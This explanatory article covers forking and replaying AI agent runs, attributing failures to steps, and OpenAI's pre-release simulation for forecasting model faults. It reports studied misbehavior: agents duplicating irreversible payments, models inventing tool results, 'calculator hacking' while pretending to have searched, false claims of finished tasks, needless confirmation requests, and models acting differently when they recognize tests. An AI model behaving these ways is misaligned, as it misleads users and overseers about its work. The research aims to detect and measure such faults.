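Many payment services prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of paying twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents in simulated services where requests timed out or arrived twice. Leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when they could check whether it had happened. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Across the faults tested, duplicates fell from 28% to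 4% when the services accepted keys on every request that changes something.

Idempotency keys make a fork safer, but they don't let it try a different payment. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so reusing a key with a different amount causes an error. If the original run paid €80, a fork that tried to pay €92 with the same key would fail, and with a new key it would make a second payment.

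Keys also work only if the agent reuses the same key when it repeats an action. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code had failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. They estimate that the agents then did further harm in 24.6% of cases (95% interval 15.6 to 34.4%), most often by repeating an action. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, letting the model choose the keys brought no detectable improvement, because it gave repeated actions new keys. When an action is irreversible, engineers should therefore fork only against test copies or simulated services.

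### Ways to restore the environment

An engineer can restore an environment by rerunning the recorded actions from the start or by loading a snapshot, a saved copy of its state. Dong and colleagues measured both methods on coding tasks in which the agent repeatedly returned to earlier points. The range in the container row is a general one they give, not a measurement from this test.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it restores |
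| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-execute recorded commands | 0.31 s, once | 14.2 s | Files and programs, if every command repeats exactly |
| Save a container's files and restart it | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Files only |
| Snapshot a virtual machine (E2B) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | The whole machine |
| Save only the changes (DeltaBox) | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | The task's files and the agent's programs |

Re-execution takes longer for later forks. At these average speeds, restoring the environment for 100 forks would take 24 minutes by re-execution, 42 seconds with virtual machines and 0.2 seconds with DeltaBox. The difference between virtual machines and DeltaBox hardly matters if each continuation then runs for several minutes. It matters more for agents that search by constantly backtracking, which spent 42 to 46% of their total time on saving and restoring with two virtual-machine systems, and 1 to 2%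 with DeltaBox.

DeltaBox is fast because a typical step changes only about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files. It saves the changed files in a new layer and keeps a frozen copy of the agent's program ready to duplicate. But its forks share one operating system and any files outside the task's folder. A fork that changes a shared file could affect the others, and their results would then not be independent.

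Whichever method engineers use, they need to check the restored state. Trofimov and Novikov re-executed 200 recorded cases in AppWorld's simulated apps. In a later pass, they required the same database contents, the same calls and the same error, and 179 of the 200 cases met all three conditions. Their snapshot tool initially skipped large tables, so it missed changes to shopping carts.

A simulated service is easier to restore. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, with all the data in one structure and tools that always give the same result for the same input. Before changing anything in a recorded run, the software repeats the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the recording exactly. However, the success rates measured this way are for a simplified shop with a fixed date and no outside customers.

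Some workflows can be forked without restoring the environment, because each step's output contains everything that later steps use. Sureshkumar tested R-LAM on a workflow of five actions that loads medical data, trains a simple classifier and measures its accuracy. R-LAM replayed the run from its logged outputs and reproduced the accuracy of 0.9877 without retraining the classifier. In a separate test, a fork changed one training setting and reused the logged results of the earlier steps. The evidence is limited to small workflows with 5 to 10 repetitions, and it is partly inconsistent. According to the paper's text, an agent without R-LAM left no structured record when a step failed, but in the results table that agent has full marks for recording failures.

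This approach would not work for the expense claim, because returning the logged result "€80 paid" to the agent doesn't record the payment in a test ledger that later steps may read.

### Three designs that answer different questions

After restoring the environment, the engineer has to decide what may vary in the forked runs. Suppose an expense agent that chooses its own tool calls is about to look up a policy. It looks up the client rule 70% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those runs. The other 30% of the time, it looks up the staff rule and succeeds in 10% of those runs, because it sometimes notices the handwritten note later. The recorded run looked up the staff rule and failed.

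| Design | Result in this example | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resample everything after the fork | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | The chance of success from this point |
| Sample the next action, then always take the likeliest token | Client rule succeeds, staff rule fails | Whether each action succeeds under one fixed continuation |
| Replace the staff lookup with the client lookup, then resample the rest | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 | The effect of changing that action |

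Resampling everything after the fork estimates the value of the prefix, as it does when forking a chain of thought. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Branching On-Policy Distillation* that the average result of these continuations is an unbiased estimate of this value if the restored state is correct and the same model generates the continuations with the same settings.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the engineer chooses where to fork after studying the recorded run, because the new continuations don't depend on how that run ended. But the average has to exclude the recorded outcome. Otherwise, an engineer who forks only failed runs would add a failure to every estimate.

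Chen and colleagues use forks to train a small model with feedback from a larger one. They generate a main run and then two continuations from each of three points in it. This generated about 19% fewer tokens than seven separate runs on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 31% fewer on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These figures don't account for restoring the environment.

Resampling is an inefficient way to study rare actions. If the agent repeats its recorded action 90% of the time, two new continuations will both repeat it 81% of the time. The engineer can instead collect different actions at the fork and compare them.

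In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fork runs together with their environment to create training data. At selected points in a run, they keep the recorded action and sample alternatives from the same model. Before trying each of these actions, they restore the environment to its state at that point, and they then continue at temperature zero until the run ends. A program checks the final result. If one action led to success and another to failure, the two become the preferred and rejected actions in a training pair.

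Training on the resulting 1,150 pairs raised the model's score from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, and from 60.6 to 62.8 on a test of function calls over several turns. On MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, the score rose from 52.8 to 56.2, but that is a gain of three tasks out of 89 and could easily be chance. Most of the model's overall improvement came from earlier training on 30,395 successful runs.

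Continuing at temperature zero requires only one continuation per action, but it can exaggerate the difference between actions. An action that normally succeeds 55% of the time may succeed in its one continuation, while an action that normally succeeds 45% of the time fails. The worse action can even look better, because the likeliest tokens form only one of many possible paths. If the deployed agent samples its tokens, an engineer comparing actions should generate several sampled continuations of each.

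### Forks found in existing runs

Without restoring an earlier state, an engineer can compare an agent's attempts at the same task and look for a point where similar runs took different directions. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched 2,677 software runs and 1,132 research runs for such points. They also looked for single runs in which an agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. They turned 502 of the 4,657 candidates into test questions in which a model must choose the better of two directions without seeing what happened next.

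The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of the questions correctly. An answer counts only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 62.3% when the earlier part of the run contained a decisive fact, and 21.0% when the evidence appeared only after much more work.

The correct answers come from recorded outcomes rather than repeated forks, so luck can affect them. Suppose one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. If an engineer runs each once and only one succeeds, there is a 40% chance that it is the worse direction. Pan and colleagues removed questions on which any of their judge models disagreed with the answer after reading the full record. Human reviewers, who had also seen summaries of the outcomes, agreed with the answer in 170 of 172 clear judgments. These checks can remove badly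 matched runs, but measuring how often each direction succeeds would require repeated continuations of both.

### Locating the step that caused a failure

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines failure attribution as finding the earliest step responsible for a failure. Asking a model to read the log to find that step is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. Researchers therefore change a step, rerun the rest and see whether the result improves.

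Resampling a step can be misleading because it also resamples every later step. Suppose that, in a failed dinner claim, the agent opens an email before it reads the receipt. Resampling the first step gives the agent another chance to read the receipt, so about 76% of the new runs succeed. Opening the email then appears to have caused the failure, even though it was harmless.

Shah's solution is to select the latest step at which resampling still improves the result by a statistically significant amount. This step is the last detectable chance to rescue the run, and it may come after the original mistake. For example, if the agent misreads a receipt and a later check catches the error 20% of the time, the rule could select the check instead of the misreading. The selected step can also change with the sample size, because more continuations can reveal a small chance of rescue at a later step.

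Canale and Soulis separate the effect of a new action from the effect of simply trying again. They replace one action and run five continuations, then replay the original action at the same point and run five more. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the replacement.

They used this method to test how well 13 models could repair 62 failed runs by changing one action in each. Grok 4.7 scored highest. With its changes, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, 51.3 percentage points more than with the original actions. None of the differences between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and every model failed to repair the same five runs.

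Replaying the original action unchanged at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Canale and Soulis say their comparison removes that many percentage points of luck from every model's score, but their figures imply a reduction of only about 2 to 12 points. The models usually chose late steps, where the agent was less likely to recover without help.

The proposed repairs also varied between runs. When GPT-6 Luna examined the same failures again, it chose the same step for 74% of them. Its average score fell only from 37.1 to 33.5 points, but the effect on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. An engineer investigating one incident should therefore test several proposed repairs and run more than five continuations of each.

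Without a comparison like this, a repair is hard to tell from a lucky rerun. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Rerunning the whole task at temperature zero reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded results up to a chosen point and running the rest live reproduced it 81% of the time. One targeted change at that point repaired 20% of the failures, while the best method that restarted the task repaired 7% in up to three attempts. Some of the 20% may still be luck, because the live part can vary even without the change.

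Other studies report higher repair rates, but with weaker tests. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success, and reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). It ran the result only for the 201 repairs on programming tasks. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the change would have worked. If such a model wrongly predicted success 10% of the time, three independent proposals would produce at least one false repair 27% of the time. *DoVer* (2025) edits messages and reruns the agents from that point. It recovered 18 to 28% of failed attempts on web and general-assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of math problems.

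*AgenTracer* (2025) also inserts faults into successful runs. It combines these with corrected failures to get more than 2,000 runs with a labelled error, and uses them to train a model to find errors. An inserted fault has a known location, but it may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own.

The success of a repair doesn't show what originally caused the failure. In an example by Canale and Soulis, an agent skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would work. Correcting the refund is enough to rescue this run, but fixing the missing lookup would also help prevent similar failures.

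Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong. If the agent misreads the receipt and a later check misses the error, correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them separately gives each full responsibility. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values. The method holds steps at their recorded actions, adding one at a time in many different orders, and resamples the rest. A step's share is the average increase in the failure rate when it is added to those held. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Their sum, 0.89, is close to the exact total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

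## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

Engineers can also fork a recorded conversation using a different model from the original. OpenAI does this before a release to forecast how often a new model will misbehave with real users, and calls the method Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

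### From recorded conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of fault, then have a grader model count every known kind.
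5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If 20 of 100,000 new replies misstate what a tool returned, the forecast for that fault is 20 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were misaligned behavior, such as inventing facts. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, programs that call the model directly, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

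### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 both have an error of about 1.5. The median error of its forecasts was also 1.5, and the largest errors were around ten times bigger.

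The team compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each fault will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The test covers nine of the 20 kinds of fault, and all nine involve harmful content.

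The forecasts did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of one of these nine faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 (92%), while Challenging Prompts got it right in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of fault, the forecasts got the direction of changes this large right 84% of the time.

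Thirteen cases are too few to be sure of the difference between the two methods. They disagreed on five cases, and the forecasts were right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right in all five 6.25% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content. No model had failed a Challenging Prompt on that subject, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Developers also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the forecasts were right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

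Predicting the rate itself was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
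| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This behavior was forecast to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But on the study's main score, which measures how surprising the actual counts were given the forecast, the misses on calculator hacking and invented facts outweighed the success on tool results. The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates over three releases, but this mostly reflects that some faults are always far more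 common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts and GPT-5.2's rates both correlate at just under 0.9 with the actual rates.

The forecasts beat Challenging Prompts on six of nine faults (p = 0.047), but this was not a clean test. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, improved the simulation afterwards and froze new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected errors in the figures for both simpler methods.

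The method can also reveal faults that nobody was tracking. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. They searched in hindsight for one fairly common fault, so the result provides little evidence about rarer ones.

### Earlier turns written by the old model

The method's main weakness is that the old model wrote the earlier replies and the user was reacting to them, so the conversation might have gone differently with the new model. *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* identifies this as off-policy evaluation, the long-standing reinforcement learning problem of estimating how one decision-maker would perform from data that another produced.

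Errors that build up over several turns are the easiest to miss. Suppose the new model makes a mistake in 1% of its replies while the conversation is sound, but in half of its replies after its first mistake. If the old model's conversations contain no such mistakes, the simulated rate will be 1%. In real conversations, the average rate would be 3.1% over ten replies and 11% over 50. The forecast can also be too high, because the new model may repeat the old model's mistakes when it wouldn't have made them on its own.

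Williams and colleagues measured the effect by also having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations after the release. In these, GPT-5.4 had written the earlier turns and users had reacted to it. Let r be GPT-5.4's actual fault rate, s the rate when it continues its own conversations in the simulation, and f the forecast, which comes from continuing GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

r/f = (r/s) × (s/f).

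The first factor, r/s, measures how far the simulation's software and tools differ from the real service. The second, s/f, measures the effect of using the old model's conversations, including different user reactions, any build-up of errors and changes in what people ask about. The largest error from this second source was a factor of about 2.5, so at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error must have come from the simulation. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live service, a problem it has since fixed.

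This is good evidence that the old model's turns did not badly distort these forecasts, but it covers only one pair of similar models in ordinary chat. The graders also judged only the last reply in each conversation, so they could miss a gradual drift in which every reply looks acceptable. Encouragement of emotional reliance might develop this way over many turns, and its forecast was too low by a factor of three. The old conversations can explain a factor of up to 2.5 of that error, but the published rates don't show how much they did explain.

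The team also tried simulating several turns instead of one, but saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no figures. They acknowledge that a single reply may not capture how the user and model adapt to each other, and that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Replaying newer conversations may help. A fault's rate typically varied more from week to week with the same model than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI also updated the system prompt. The team sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks the most recent traffic would have been better.

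A developer could instead send copies of live requests to the new model without showing users its replies. This tests the new model on current data, but users are still responding to the old model. They respond to the new model only once the developer releases it to a small share of users, who are then exposed to any faults.

Errors have more chances to build up in longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole trajectories.

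### Faults too rare to appear

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and 37% of such samples would not contain it.

If a developer checks 100,000 simulated replies for a fault and finds none, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the fault's rate is about 3 in 100,000. If the released model then writes a billion replies, up to 30,000 of them could contain the fault. Checking a million replies without finding the fault would lower the limit to 3,000 per billion, and lowering it to 100 per billion would take 30 million replies. These limits assume that the simulation matches real use and that the grader never misses a fault. If the grader misses half the faults, the limits double.

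False alarms matter too when faults are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 50,000 adds 2 per 100,000 to the measured rate. GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000, so such errors would make up almost half of it. Comparing the forecast with later traffic won't reveal them, because the same grader inflates both figures.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting the estimate for this. Suppose 1% of replies concern medicine doses, and the developer finds no dangerous answer in 100,000 of them. The upper limit for this group is still 3 in 100,000, but the group contains only 10 million of the billion replies, so at most about 300 replies in it would be dangerous. The developer would need a separate sample to find dangerous advice in conversations that don't look risky.

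### A rate across conversations and a probability within one

A forecast of 3 faults per 100,000 replies estimates the average of q(h) over all conversation prefixes, where q(h) is the probability that the model's reply to prefix h contains the fault. The average would be the same whether every prefix had a 0.003% chance of causing the fault or three prefixes in 100,000 always caused it and the rest never did.

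The developer can't distinguish these cases by sampling one reply from each prefix, but can by generating, say, 100 new replies to a prefix that produced a fault. If all 100 contain the fault, something in that conversation triggers it reliably, and the developer can look for the trigger. If none do, the first reply was probably a rare accident. As with other forks, the estimate of the fault rate should leave out the original reply.

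The difference also matters to users who receive a faulty reply and ask for another. In the first case they will almost certainly get a good one, but in the second they will get the same fault again.

The forecast is also a rate per reply, not per conversation. If every reply independently has a 0.003% chance of a fault, a conversation with 20 replies has a 0.06% chance of containing one or more. If faults cluster, fewer conversations are affected, but each of those contains more faults. Long conversations also influence the forecast more, because the method samples user messages. A conversation with 50 user messages is 50 times as likely to supply a sampled message as a conversation with one.

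### Whether models recognize the simulation

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the examples from six conventional test sets. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

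GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 27% of a set of tests for scheming. One commenter on a forum post about the study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that the rate was higher in real conversations than in simulated ones because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious.

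In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the results don't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests for agents with their behavior in similar real situations, and found that all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Conventional tests can therefore overestimate models' faults if the models misunderstand what the tests measure.

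### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before finishing its reply, and the new model will often make different calls from the old one. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, such as a data leak.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent, Codex. The simulating model had four aids:

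- the original trajectory, so that it could give the same answer to the same call;
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To test the simulation, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, which is close to chance. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still spot the difference. As with other simulated tools, a convincing response can also be wrong.

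A more direct check compares the simulation's fault rates with known ones. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding trajectories with simulated tools, its fault rates were just about within the margin of error of those in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on internal Codex work, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers the method alongside monitoring during training and internal use.

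### Using public conversations

Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations, but they can apply the same method to public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader counted faults of 19 kinds in the replies.

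The resulting rates were informative but rough estimates of the rates in real use, with a correlation of 0.65 and 95% of them within a factor of 11. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

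The forecasts were worst for six faults linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the others. Their average error across all misaligned behavior, including these six faults, is only 3.6, so the two figures must average the errors differently.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

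Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behavior in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how models behave when the stakes are high, or that common faults also dominate Petri's scores. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. GPT-5.4 may also favor other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

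WildChat is a poor source for studying errors that build up during a conversation. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.
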